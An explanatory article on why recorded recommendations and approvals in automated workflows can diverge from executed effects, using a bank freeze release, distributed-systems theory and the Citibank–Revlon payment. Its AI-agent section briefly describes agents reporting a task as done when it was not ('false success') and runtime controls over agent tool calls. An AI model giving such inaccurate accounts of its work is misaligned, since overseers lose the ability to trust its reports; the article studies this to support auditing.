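# Gaps between recorded recommendations and executed actions in automated workflows

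## How a recommendation becomes an action, and what each step records

In an automated workflow, software carries a decision through a series of steps, from the person or program that makes it to the systems that act on it. Banks use these workflows to freeze and release accounts, hospitals to order medicines, and government agencies to start and stop benefit payments. Typically one system recommends an action, a person or another program approves it, and further systems carry it out. Each system writes its own record. Together these records form an audit trail, a time-ordered account that managers, regulators and courts later use to reconstruct who decided what and what happened next. The trail can mislead them when there is a gap, which is any difference between the recorded recommendation or approval and the effect that followed.

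### An account freeze and its release

Suppose that on Monday 2 March a bank customer receives $4,200 from a stranger. The bank's fraud model, which scores transactions for signs of fraud, recommends freezing the account. A reviewer agrees, and the bank blocks the account and switches off the debit card. The money was payment for a car, and on Thursday the customer uploads the sale contract. On Friday a different reviewer approves releasing the account. The customer's rent is due the following Monday.

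A freeze is a restriction, meaning that it limits a person or account until someone lifts it. If the release fails, the restriction stays in place and the bank's systems keep working normally.

The release starts with a *recommendation*. At 10:02 on Friday the fraud model scores the case again, this time with the sale contract, and recommends lifting the block. The model's log records the score, input data, model version and time. An auditor can tell from the log what the model's output was, but not whether anyone read it.

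At 14:10 the reviewer presses "approve" in the case system, the software in which staff read cases and enter decisions. This *approval* records a user name, a time and a case number. It proves that someone logged in under that name agreed to something, but if the entry reads only "release case 4471", it does not prove which accounts and cards the reviewer had in mind. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a set of proposed rules for organisations that switch between AI providers, covers a similar problem in purchasing, where a manager approves an order and the software then changes the delivery address. The rules require a new approval for the changed order. Without that requirement, the file would contain a genuine approval and a changed order that no manager had seen.

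A valid approval can also go stale if the facts, the policy or the approver's authority change after it is given. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evaluation-execution gap". At the bank, a court order against the customer that arrives at 14:30 would undercut a release approved at 14:10 but not yet sent. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, the paper's system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions before they went out and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. Because the cases were scripted, these figures don't show how common stale approvals are in practice.

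*Dispatch* is the sending of the instruction. At 14:11 a workflow program, which connects the bank's systems, picks up the approved case and sends two messages. One instructs the account ledger to remove the block, and the other instructs an outside card processor to switch the card back on. These are linked operations, meaning that they serve one task, which is incomplete if only one succeeds. The workflow program's log records what it sent, where and when. Majid keeps this record separate from the approval because a system can fail after someone gives permission but before it sends anything. Even a dispatch record may not prove that a message was sent. In Majid's design, the software marks the permission as used just before sending, so that it cannot send the same instruction twice. If it crashes between those two steps, the permission is marked as used even though the message may never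 have been sent.

*Execution* happens in the receiving systems. The ledger runs the command and records the account number, the command and the result in its own log. This entry is good evidence that the command ran, and on which account. The card processor records a similar entry, but its log belongs to another company and the bank may be unable to read it.

The customer cares about the *effect*, the lasting change that execution leaves. In this case, the ledger no longer marks the account as blocked, and the card works in a shop. The current data in the affected system is evidence of the effect, and a payment that goes through is better evidence. Neither shows how the change came about, because the account would look the same if a branch clerk had lifted the block by hand.

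Finally, the receiving system sends back an *acknowledgement*, a message that it has received or completed the instruction. The workflow program passes this message to the case system, which changes the status from "approved" to "released". Software can easily treat receipt as completion. Mozilla's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference on the standard replies of web servers, lists "202 Accepted", which means that the server has received the request but has not yet acted on it. If the workflow program treats that reply as success, the case system will show "released" while the instruction is still waiting in a queue.

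An acknowledgement that a message was delivered doesn't show that the recipient acted on it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) illustrates this with the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. Applications got little use out of these acknowledgements, because something could still go wrong after a message reached the right computer and before that computer acted on it. The paper argues that the sender needs confirmation that the action was carried out, which only the target application can give. Sometimes no reply arrives at all, and the sender can't tell whether the instruction ran.

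### Checking the effect itself

An organisation that does not want to rely on acknowledgements can use *read-back*, which means querying the affected system to check the result. After the ledger acknowledges the release, the workflow program requests the account's current status. Saltzer and colleagues described an early version for file transfers. The receiving program reads the stored copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and returns it to the sender. The transfer counts as complete only if this checksum matches the original file's.

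"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes what happened on an MIT network that had no end-to-end check. The network checked every packet on each hop between machines, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But the checks covered only the links between machines, and one machine along the route had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied internally. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

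*Reconciliation* means comparing the records of two systems afterwards to find differences. Every night the bank could compare the case system's list of released accounts with the ledger's list of blocked ones; any account on both lists needs attention. Reconciliation is slower than read-back, but it can catch a release for which no instruction was ever sent. Read-back normally misses these cases because a program reads back only after it has sent an instruction. To find them, the nightly comparison has to include releases with the status "approved" as well as those marked "released". Neither check finds a change in data that it does not query. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that re-reading the record a command was meant to update can miss an unapproved change that the same command caused elsewhere.

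### Six kinds of gap

The release can fail in six ways. The right-hand column shows the status a manager would see in the case system, assuming the system relies only on the ledger's acknowledgement.

| Kind of gap | In the account release | Status in the case system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | The workflow program never picks up the approved case, and the account stays blocked. | "Approved" |
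| Something else done | The program sends the wrong account number, and the ledger unblocks the customer's savings account instead. | "Released" |
| Only part done | The ledger removes the block, but the card processor never switches the card back on. | "Released" |
| Done twice | The program sends the release again on Monday and removes a new block that another team placed that morning. | "Released" |
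| Done late | The instruction waits in a queue until Tuesday, a day after the rent payment fails. | "Approved", then "Released" |
| Reported as done but not done | The ledger acknowledges the instruction on receipt and then fails to run it. | "Released" |

Five of the six cases end with the same status on the screen. In the sixth, nothing happens and the status stays at "approved", which looks wrong only to someone who knows how long a release should take.

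Lifting a block twice is harmless as long as nothing has changed in between. If another team has since placed a new block for its own reasons, the repeated instruction undoes a decision that the first reviewer knew nothing about. The damage is more obvious with payments, because the same payment is sent twice.

These kinds of gap can also occur together. For example, a release can be both partial and late. An auditor who finds the card still off on Tuesday will need the logs of three systems, one of them outside the bank, to work out which step failed.

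### Bad decisions and deliberate departures

A bad recommendation that everyone carries out faithfully is not a gap. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, dealt with a real case much like the invented one. According to its *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank Wells Fargo, an automated system flagged accounts with suspect deposits for employee review from at least 2011 until October 2016. The bank then typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts, not just the suspect money. The freezes affected more than one million customers, who could not reach their funds for at least two weeks on average. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. In its public statement, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter".

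According to the order, these freezes followed the bank's policy, so read-back would have confirmed that the accounts were frozen as intended. The remedy was to change the policy so that the bank must use a smaller measure, such as a hold on the single deposit, where that is enough to prevent further fraud. The CFPB found a related problem at Bank of America, where a simple fraud filter automatically triggered freezes on unemployment benefit cards and the bank made it very hard for people to get them lifted. The difficulty there was getting the bank to decide to lift a freeze. A gap between decision and action would begin only after someone had made that decision.

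People also depart from recommendations on purpose. Suppose the first reviewer had read the model's advice to freeze the account and chosen to hold only the $4,200. The effect would then differ from the recommendation but match the reviewer's decision, which is the reviewer's to make. If the reviewer leaves no note, an auditor who compares the model's log with the ledger finds a recommended freeze and an open account, and cannot tell whether a person overruled the model or an instruction went missing.

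### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and performs actions through other software, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act with. The request concerns agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which correspond to effects in the bank example. According to NIST, agents can now work on their own for hours, write code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

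The model still produces only text. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for another program to do something, such as update a database or make a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says of its Claude models: "The model can describe these actions, but only a tool can perform them." OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, describes the process. The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The application runs the matching code and sends the output back to the model, which replies with either another call or a final answer.

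Suppose the bank hands the release to an agent with three tools, which lift a block, switch on a card and text the customer. The model requests each in turn, the bank's software runs them, and the model finishes with a message that the account is open again. The tool call proves what the model requested. The tool's output is an acknowledgement and has the same weaknesses as any other. For example, a code sample in OpenAI's guide includes a stand-in email tool that prints the address and text, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". A programmer can see a warning in the comments, but a model that received this output would have no sign that the email was never sent. The agent's closing message is even weaker evidence because it is just more generated text. A false success occurs when an agent reports a task as done but the state of the system shows otherwise.

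Where a tool runs determines who holds the record of its execution. According to Anthropic, the customer's own application runs the code in most cases, so a bank could log every step itself. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the customer receives an account of what ran and what it returned.

Agents also make it harder to determine what a reviewer approved. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) traces how a user's request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally a fully specified operation. A reviewer may have approved the plan to "release the customer's accounts" before any person or program had chosen the account numbers. Products also differ in what an approval covers. Majid compared the public documentation of several and found that in OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, an approval may cover a single command or a whole category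 of commands for the rest of a session. Amazon's AgentCore has a mode that checks tool calls against a policy and logs its decisions without blocking anything, so the log can show a refusal for an action that was still carried out.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about gaps comes from very different sources. Theory can show that some gaps are unavoidable in certain systems, but not how often they occur. Official investigations reconstruct single cases in great detail, usually cases that caused serious harm. Court and appeal records cover people who noticed a problem and complained. Field studies count mismatches but often cannot separate lost instructions from deliberate overrides. Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem and publishing an account of it. Experiments can check every report against the true state of the system, but they mostly use simulated offices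 and shops. Laws, standards and technical designs set out what organisations ought to record, which may differ from what they do record.

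## Why approval and execution can diverge, in theory

Gaps between approval and execution can arise even when every program works as designed. They can occur with a single instruction to a single system, such as an order to unblock one bank account. Some causes involve timing and what the approver could see, while others involve how programs exchange messages. When a task needs several instructions, some can also succeed while others fail.

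### Facts that change after the check

The court order in the bank example arrives during the check-to-use interval, the time between the check behind an approval and the action that relies on that approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), which presents a design for controlling AI agents in engineering, proposes repeating the checks immediately before the action takes effect. Software would confirm that the object and the policy are still the ones the reviewer approved, that the reviewer still has authority, and that nobody has already used the approval.

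A later check shortens the interval but doesn't eliminate it. If the workflow program looks for court orders at 14:30:00 and the ledger removes the block at 14:30:01, an order can still arrive in between. To eliminate the interval, the receiving system must perform the check and the change as one indivisible, or "atomic", step. For example, the ledger could accept the instruction "remove this block if the account record is still version 88" and reject it if anyone has edited the record since. The bank can build this into its own ledger but not into the card processor's system. Even an atomic check covers only facts that someone has recorded. If someone discovers on Monday that the sale contract is a forgery, a check of the account record on Friday would have found nothing wrong.

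Services also differ in when they check authority. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, distinguish services that check it when they accept a request from services that check it when the change takes effect. Suppose a service accepts a release request at 14:11, the request waits in a queue until 14:40, and a supervisor withdraws the approval at 14:30. If the service checks on acceptance, the release is still valid. If it checks when the change takes effect, the release is unauthorised, and the service itself has to stop it, because a caller can't recall an accepted request unless the service offers a way to cancel. To judge whether the release was proper, an auditor needs to know the service's rule as well as all three times.

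### What the approver did not see

A reviewer usually approves a description, such as "release case 4471", and software then turns it into one of the many operations that would fit. Koch's design ties each approval to a digest, a short code computed from the exact content. If anyone later changes the content, the digest changes and the approval no longer matches. *Janus* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, describes Cordon, a system that ties a human approval to "one transaction object, action, sink, and time window", where the sink is the destination.

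These measures can prove that the operation sent is the one attached to the approval, but not that the reviewer understood it. The exact operation may be a page of field names and codes, so case systems show a summary instead. Unless a program guarantees that the summary matches the operation, what the reviewer approves can still differ from what the system executes.

Even a request that specifies the exact operation may omit some of its effects, because these depend on the receiving system's settings. When an account's status changes, for example, that system may send a letter, restart scheduled payments or notify a credit agency. Zhu and colleagues point out that a correct final state can hide an extra irreversible action, so a test must also examine the history of effects. If a release runs twice and each run texts the customer, the account ends up exactly as approved, but the customer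 receives two messages.

### A reply that never arrives

Suppose the bank also owes the customer a refund of a $35 fee it charged during the freeze. The workflow program sends the refund instruction to the ledger, waits 30 seconds and receives no reply. The instruction may have been lost on the way, so the ledger never paid. The ledger may have paid, but its reply was lost. Or the instruction may still be waiting in a queue, in which case the ledger will pay later. This is an unknown outcome, because all three cases produce the same 30 seconds of silence.

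Querying the ledger doesn't always establish whether a retry is safe. If the query shows the refund, the program can stop, but if it doesn't, the instruction may still be in the queue, and sending another would lead to two payments. Some systems also take time to display a change they have already made. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't accept a missing record as proof that a retry is safe. The program also needs a reliable upper limit on how long the service can take to carry out a request it has accepted. Without that limit, the program can't rule out a late payment, however long it waits.

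Sending more messages cannot remove all the uncertainty. The bank could confirm that it received the ledger's reply, and the ledger could confirm that confirmation, but the sender of the last message would still not know whether it arrived. This is known as the Two Generals' Problem.

### The two generals problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at the same time, but if only one attacks, it loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

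General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. General B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it, so B won't attack either. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived. Even if every messenger gets through, neither general attacks, because whoever sent the last message can't know whether it arrived.

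Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no finite number of messages is enough. With no messages, B has never heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Assume that k messages are too few, and suppose that k + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since both generals must attack if either does, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives. The last message is then unnecessary, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. *Common knowledge revisited* states that any correct protocol for this problem guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

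Lecture notes from UT Austin apply the puzzle to two computers on an unreliable network, for instance when a customer moves $100 from a bank account to a credit card account. The machines cannot use messages and retries to guarantee that both perform the same operation at the same time, even if every message gets through.

This result rules out only a guarantee that two parties will act together; one party can still learn what the other has done. If the ledger pays the refund and its reply arrives, the workflow program has confirmation of the payment. The ledger gets no confirmation that its reply arrived, but it has already paid and doesn't need any. For a single instruction, then, the problem occurs only when no reply arrives.

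Sending extra copies of a message can also make it very unlikely that none arrives. If the network loses one message in a hundred, each independently, it will lose all three copies of a message one time in a million, which is close enough to certainty of delivery for most business purposes. But sending three copies of a refund instruction is safe only if the ledger processes them as one request.

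### Committing together or not at all

The generals had to attack at the same moment. It is easier to ensure only that the two sides never end up with opposite outcomes. Databases do this with transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or none do. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) explains how several computers can carry out a transaction using two-phase commit.

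Suppose the bank's ledger and the card processor both support the method, and a third program acts as coordinator. In the first phase, the coordinator asks both to prepare. The ledger works out the change, saves it to storage that survives a crash, and replies that it is prepared. From then on it must be able to finish the change and may not back out on its own. The card processor does the same. In the second phase, if both are prepared, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them to go ahead. If either refuses or does not answer in time, the coordinator tells both to abort, and the account and the card stay unchanged.

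Two-phase commit thus rules out a partial release as a final result, but the two changes may not happen at the same moment. The ledger may remove the block while the commit message to the card processor is still in transit, leaving the account open but the card off until the message arrives.

The drawback is that the participants can get stuck. If the coordinator fails after both have replied that they are prepared, neither can determine its decision. The ledger can't abort on its own because the coordinator may already have sent the card processor a commit instruction, and it can't commit because the coordinator may have decided to abort. Both participants have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator. For a release, the restriction stays in place during that wait, even though everyone concerned has agreed to lift it.

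Two protocols reduce this blocking problem. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes three-phase commit, which adds a "pre-commit" round so that a crashed participant no longer keeps the coordinator from reporting the outcome. Gray and Lamport propose Paxos Commit, which replaces the single coordinator with a group of 2F + 1 and keeps going as long as F + 1 of them work, so a group of five can lose any two and still work. However, they also cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which implies that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic method can both keep the outcomes consistent and guarantee progress once even a single fault is possible.

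For most workflows, the bigger obstacle is that every participant must take part in the protocol. Zhu and colleagues write, "A local transaction cannot make an uncooperative remote service atomic." A text message service, for example, typically has a command to send a message but none to prepare one.

### Undoing steps with sagas

Transactions also work poorly for tasks that last hours or days, because the database usually locks the records involved until the end and everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn. For each one, a programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, which undoes it. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

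- T1, T2, …, Tn (the whole task), or
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1 (the task up to some step j, and then the compensations in reverse order).

If a customer wants seats on five flights and the fourth is full, the system books the first three and then cancels them. Garcia-Molina and Salem stress that such a compensation does not restore the old state of the database, because other customers may have booked seats on the same flights in the meantime. The compensation must therefore subtract one from each flight's current number of reservations. Writing back the old number would erase the other bookings.

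Because each short transaction takes effect immediately, other people and programs can see and use the intermediate results. This matters when the first step of a saga lifts a restriction. If the bank unfreezes the account, fails at a later step and freezes the account again as compensation, the customer may have spent the money in the meantime. The account would then be frozen as before, but with a lower balance.

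Some actions cannot really be undone. Garcia-Molina and Salem's extreme example is a transaction that fires a missile. For a printed check, they suggest a message asking the bank to stop payment. For a letter, they suggest a second letter explaining the problem, which may clear up the misunderstanding, although the recipient will already have read the first.

*Atomix* (2026) presents a system for controlling when an agent's tool calls take effect, and tests this problem with real message delivery. The experiment aborted workflows for five reasons, including a tool failure and a timeout, with 100 trials of each. Under four of the five, a saga-style method sent messages that should not have gone out. Holding each message until the rest of the workflow had committed prevented all such messages, and every valid message still went through. Two older methods did equally well, but only because the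 experimenters had fully adapted them to the email tool. The result supports putting irreversible steps last, although the reply to the final step can still get lost.

A compensation can also fail. If the program that should cancel the seat has a bug, running it again will probably hit the same bug, and Garcia-Molina and Salem describe the system as stuck, unable to abort the task or finish it. They suggest using an alternative version of the step or, less elegantly, having a programmer repair it by hand. When several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reports that a system called SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the operation that undoes each tool call, and the model may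 invent a wrong one. Many systems have no rollback mechanism at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state over long periods, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system continues from the last completed step instead of undoing earlier ones. It needs no compensations but assumes that every step will eventually succeed if retried enough times. Forward recovery suits lifting a restriction, such as an account freeze, because it completes the release that the reviewer approved, whereas undoing a half-finished release would restore the freeze.

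### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that the account release consists of five operations. The bank's software removes the block, switches on the card, restarts scheduled payments, refunds the $35 fee and texts the customer. Suppose also that each operation succeeds 99% of the time and that failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times:

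0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

About 49 releases in 1,000 are therefore incomplete. With twenty operations, the chance of complete success falls to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, so about 182 tasks in 1,000 are incomplete. Saltzer and colleagues made the same calculation for networks. If a network drops one message in a hundred, the probability that a whole file arrives falls exponentially with its length.

If the software attempts all five operations even after one fails, about 48 of the 49 failed releases lack exactly one step. If it stops at the first failure, about 10 complete no steps and 39 stop partway through. In both cases most of the failures are partial, so a quick look at the account could suggest that the release had worked.

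For a twenty-step task to return to a 99% completion rate, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 times. An organisation that adds steps to a workflow without making each one more reliable should therefore expect more incomplete tasks, even if every team meets its own target.

In practice, failures are often not independent. All five operations may rely on one login service, for example, and fail together when it goes down. Zhu and colleagues also assume independence in their main tests, and note that correlated failures need separate information about which faults occur together. Even without that information, the separate failure rates limit how many tasks can be incomplete. If each operation fails 1% of the time, the number of incomplete tasks per 1,000 ranges from 10, if the failures always coincide, to 50, the sum of the separate rates, if they never do.

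| Operations in the task | Incomplete per 1,000 if failures are independent | Incomplete per 1,000 under any pattern of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 49 | 10 to 50 |
| 10 | 96 | 10 to 100 |
| 20 | 182 | 10 to 200 |

For a single task, then, assuming independence gives an answer close to the worst case. The assumption is far more dangerous for retries. If every attempt has a 1% chance of failure, one retry per operation cuts the number of incomplete five-step releases from 49 in 1,000 to about one in 2,000. But if operations fail because the case file contains the wrong card number, every retry will fail too, and the number stays at 49 in 1,000. Failures that share a cause also come in clusters, so a bank might see no incomplete releases for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon.

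### How a retry pays a refund twice

Retrying an instruction can cause it to be carried out twice. At 14:11:00 the workflow program sends the instruction to refund $35. The ledger adds $35 to the account one second later, but its reply gets lost. At 14:11:30 the program times out and sends the instruction again. The ledger cannot recognise the repeat, so it adds another $35 and replies "paid", and this time the reply arrives.

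The customer now has $70. The workflow program's log shows one attempt that timed out and one that succeeded, which looks like a single refund after a brief network problem. An auditor would have to check the account to find the second payment.

Giving up after a timeout is no better than retrying. Suppose 10 refunds time out, and the ledger paid 6 of them and never received the other 4. Retrying all 10 would pay 6 customers twice, while retrying none would leave 4 customers without a refund. No rule based on the timeout alone can get all 10 right, because a timeout looks the same whether or not the refund was paid. Reversing the payments as a precaution would also fail, because it would take $35 from each customer who never received a refund.

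A more reliable network wouldn't solve this. Saltzer and colleagues observe that a network can filter out duplicates it creates itself, but it treats a request repeated by an application as a new message. Only the application can identify the two messages as the same request. They give the example of a user who gets no response from a remote computer and starts a second login.

### Idempotency keys

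An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Add $35" is not idempotent, but "Remove block number 17" is, because there is nothing left to remove the second time. "Remove any block on this account" is not, because a repeat could also remove a block added after the first attempt.

An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat even an operation such as "add $35". Before the first attempt, the workflow program creates and saves a unique label for the refund, such as "4471-fee-refund", which it sends with every attempt. The ledger checks whether it has already accepted a request with that label. If not, it pays the refund and stores the label. If it has, it returns the earlier result and pays nothing. The workflow program can therefore retry after a timeout, whether or not the first attempt went through.

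The ledger must make the payment and store the label in one atomic step. If it paid first and crashed before storing the label, it would treat the next attempt as new and pay again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath AI agents, discusses RIFL, a system that prevents duplicates in this way by giving requests stable identities and keeping lasting records of completed ones. It also describes a mathematical proof that Durable Functions, a system for running long tasks, behaves as if no faults had occurred. The proof excludes calls to outside services, because repeated attempts can produce visible duplicates there.

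Zhu and colleagues list several conditions on which the protection depends. The receiving service has to support keys, since a sender that keeps its own list of requests can't stop the receiver from acting twice. Keys may expire, and a retry after expiry is as dangerous as one without a key. The sender must also reuse the same key when it retries. If an AI agent responds to a timeout by making a new tool call, and the surrounding software gives every call a new key, the ledger will process the retry as a second refund. Finally, the reply to a repeated request may be out of date. If the ledger removed a block at 14:11 and another team placed a new one at 14:20, a retry at 14:25 can accurately return "removed" for an account that is blocked again.

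Keys, queries and waiting still leave some outcomes unknown. Zhu and colleagues tested recovery programs on 37 simulated cases and gave them a full list of the faults that might have occurred. The four best programs could each prove that the task was complete in 28 cases. Language models reached proven completion in 9 of 58 runs when they had only the evidence, and in 30 of 58 when a planning program also recommended each next action. In both conditions, software blocked any action that could have caused a new violation, so the conditions differed in how much work the models finished.

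### What a record upstream can establish

Saltzer and colleagues called the general principle behind many of these cases the *end-to-end argument*. They argued that some functions, such as delivering data reliably or removing duplicates, can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. Measures within the network can save time or effort but can't replace the check at the ends.

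The argument was about where to place functions in a computer system, but it has a consequence for records that can be derived precisely from Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge. In their definition, a program knows a fact only if the fact is true in every situation the program can't distinguish from its current one. Suppose the workflow program writes "release sent" in its log at 14:11. The ledger might then remove the block, or it might crash before doing so. The program has received the same messages in both cases up to the moment of writing, so it writes the same entry. The entry therefore can't establish that the block was removed.

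The same reasoning applies to an approval, a tool call and an acknowledgement that the ledger sends on receipt, all of which come before the effect. A reply that the ledger sends after making the change is different, because a correctly working ledger would not send it unless it had made the change. If the workflow program stores that reply, its log contains evidence of the effect. Where and when the information originated therefore matters more than which system stores it. Even this evidence covers only the moment of the reply, since someone may freeze the account again a minute later.

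Saltzer and colleagues discuss an exception. A sophisticated receiving computer can, when it accepts a message, also take responsibility for ensuring that the application acts on it. If that guarantee holds, "accepted" is good evidence that the action will follow. But they exclude applications that may refuse the request, and actions that should happen only if other computers succeed with theirs. Lifting a freeze can fall into both groups, because the ledger may refuse the request under a court order and the release is incomplete without the card.

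It can also be hard to say where the end is. For the workflow program, it may be the ledger's account record, but for the customer it is the shop where the card has to work. Reading back the ledger confirms only the ledger's state, and the card terminal may still refuse the payment. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and they warn that designers must choose the end points carefully.

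Upstream records are useful even if they can't establish the effect. They can reveal a failure sooner. Saltzer and colleagues note that early checks save a sender from discovering only at the end that a long transfer has failed. Similarly, a missing acknowledgement can alert the bank within seconds, before a nightly reconciliation. Upstream records also help locate a fault. If the workflow program's log shows that it sent the release and the ledger's log has no record of it, the auditor can start by checking the connection between them.

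Upstream records can prove that an action did not happen. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the system writes each command of a saga to the log before taking any action. If the software keeps to this order and the log is intact, a missing entry proves that the system never started that step. An entry proves only that the system was about to act. If a system writes the log after acting instead, a crash can leave an action without an entry.

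Only upstream records can show who decided what, and only the ledger can show the resulting state, so neither can replace the other. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, builds on the same idea and treats a model's proposal, the external effect and the evidence about that effect as not interchangeable. Koch proposes linking the records so that the record of the effect names the same object and action as the record of the approval.

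How much checking is worthwhile depends on the costs. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of banks, which audit their accounts anyway and so find both withdrawals from the wrong account and errors in the underlying database. They argue that a bank may therefore do better with cheap software that makes database errors very rare than with expensive software that rules them out. This works for errors that a bank can correct afterwards, but less well for a customer whose rent payment fails over the weekend, because the audit finds the error only after it has caused harm.

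### How often this happens

These arguments don't show how common gaps are. The two generals problem shows that a particular guarantee is impossible on any network that can lose messages, however rarely it loses them. The calculation above assumes that each step succeeds 99% of the time. At 99.99%, a five-step release would be incomplete about once in 2,000 times, and at 90% it would be incomplete about 41% of the time. Estimating how often real releases are incomplete therefore requires measuring how often their steps succeed.

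The tests in this literature don't show how often these failures occur in practice either. Zhu and colleagues give each possible fault in their simulations a weight, but state that the weights are their own inputs, not estimates of how often incidents occur. The *Atomix* experiment triggered each of its five causes of failure 100 times, although in a real office timeouts may happen daily and another cause may never occur.

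It is also hard to tell from theory which causes matter most in practice. Lost replies and crashed coordinators are easier to write proofs about than a clerk who forgets to open a queue or a field that means different things in two systems. An organisation could use idempotency keys everywhere and still find that most of its gaps come from ordinary mistakes like these.

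## Official investigations of a mistaken payment and undelivered medical orders

Ordinary mistakes rarely leave a complete public record, but two large ones have. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally paid out almost $900 million because its staff misunderstood three fields on a screen. Two months later, a new records system at a US veterans' hospital began diverting doctors' orders to a list that the doctors could not see. In both cases the software worked as its designers had intended, with no lost messages or crashed computers.

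### How Citibank repaid Revlon's loan by accident

Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the outstanding principal, almost $900 million, three years before the loan was due. Some lenders refused to return the money and Citibank sued, so the trial judge, Jesse Furman, had to reconstruct the afternoon's events in detail. *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, repeats much of his account almost word for word.

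The task was unusual. Five lenders, all managed by one investment firm, were swapping their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon owed these five the interest accrued to that day and, for administrative convenience, decided to pay interest to all the other lenders too. No lender was due any principal in cash.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the loan as if Revlon were repaying it in full. This triggered an interest payment to every lender, and the staff could then rebuild the loan with the remaining lenders and a slightly smaller balance. But the pretend repayment also included about $894 million in principal. The staff were supposed to keep that money in the bank by directing it to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no cash moves.

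Most payments made through Flexcube go to outsiders, so the software sends money out by default. Furman found that, under the bank's manual, staff had to set the "principal", "front" and "fund" fields to the wash account to override this default. All three people who handled the payment believed that setting "principal" was enough.

Citibank required three people to review each such payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. The *maker* entered the instructions, putting the wash account in the "principal" field and leaving the other two fields unchanged. The *checker* reviewed the entry and saw the setting he expected. He then emailed the *approver*, a senior manager in Delaware, to say that the principal was set to wash, and the approver replied that it looked good. When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without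 showing how much, and asked whether to continue. Because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning looked normal, and the checker clicked "yes".

The payments went out at around 6 p.m., about an hour after Revlon's interest money had arrived.

### Three approvals of the same misunderstanding

Three people had agreed that the principal should go to the wash account, so an auditor who read only the approvals would find nothing wrong. The software executed the instruction exactly as entered. The gap arose because the maker entered field settings that did not match what the three had agreed.

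Some of the safeguards described earlier would not have helped. Koch's digest of the approved content, for example, would have matched, because nobody changed the entry after the checker reviewed it.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently missed one error in 20, all three would miss only one error in 8,000. But Citibank's three reviewers shared a false belief about the fields, so having the second and third check the same screen added almost no protection. Only the warning could have given them new information, because it concerned what the software was about to do, not what the staff had typed. If the warning had shown a total of about $900 million, the checker could have compared it with the $7.8 million he expected to send.

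Citibank found the error the next day, when staff reviewed the previous day's transactions and saw that the principal had left the bank. Reconciliation had worked as intended, but a payment to outsiders is hard to undo. The only compensating action available was to ask the recipients to return the money, and they had little reason to agree. Traders were valuing the loan at only 20% to 30% of its face value because they thought Revlon was deeply insolvent, so full repayment was worth three to five times the market price. Many of the lenders who kept the money had already authorised a lawsuit against Revlon and Citibank, and their representative filed it the afternoon after the payment.

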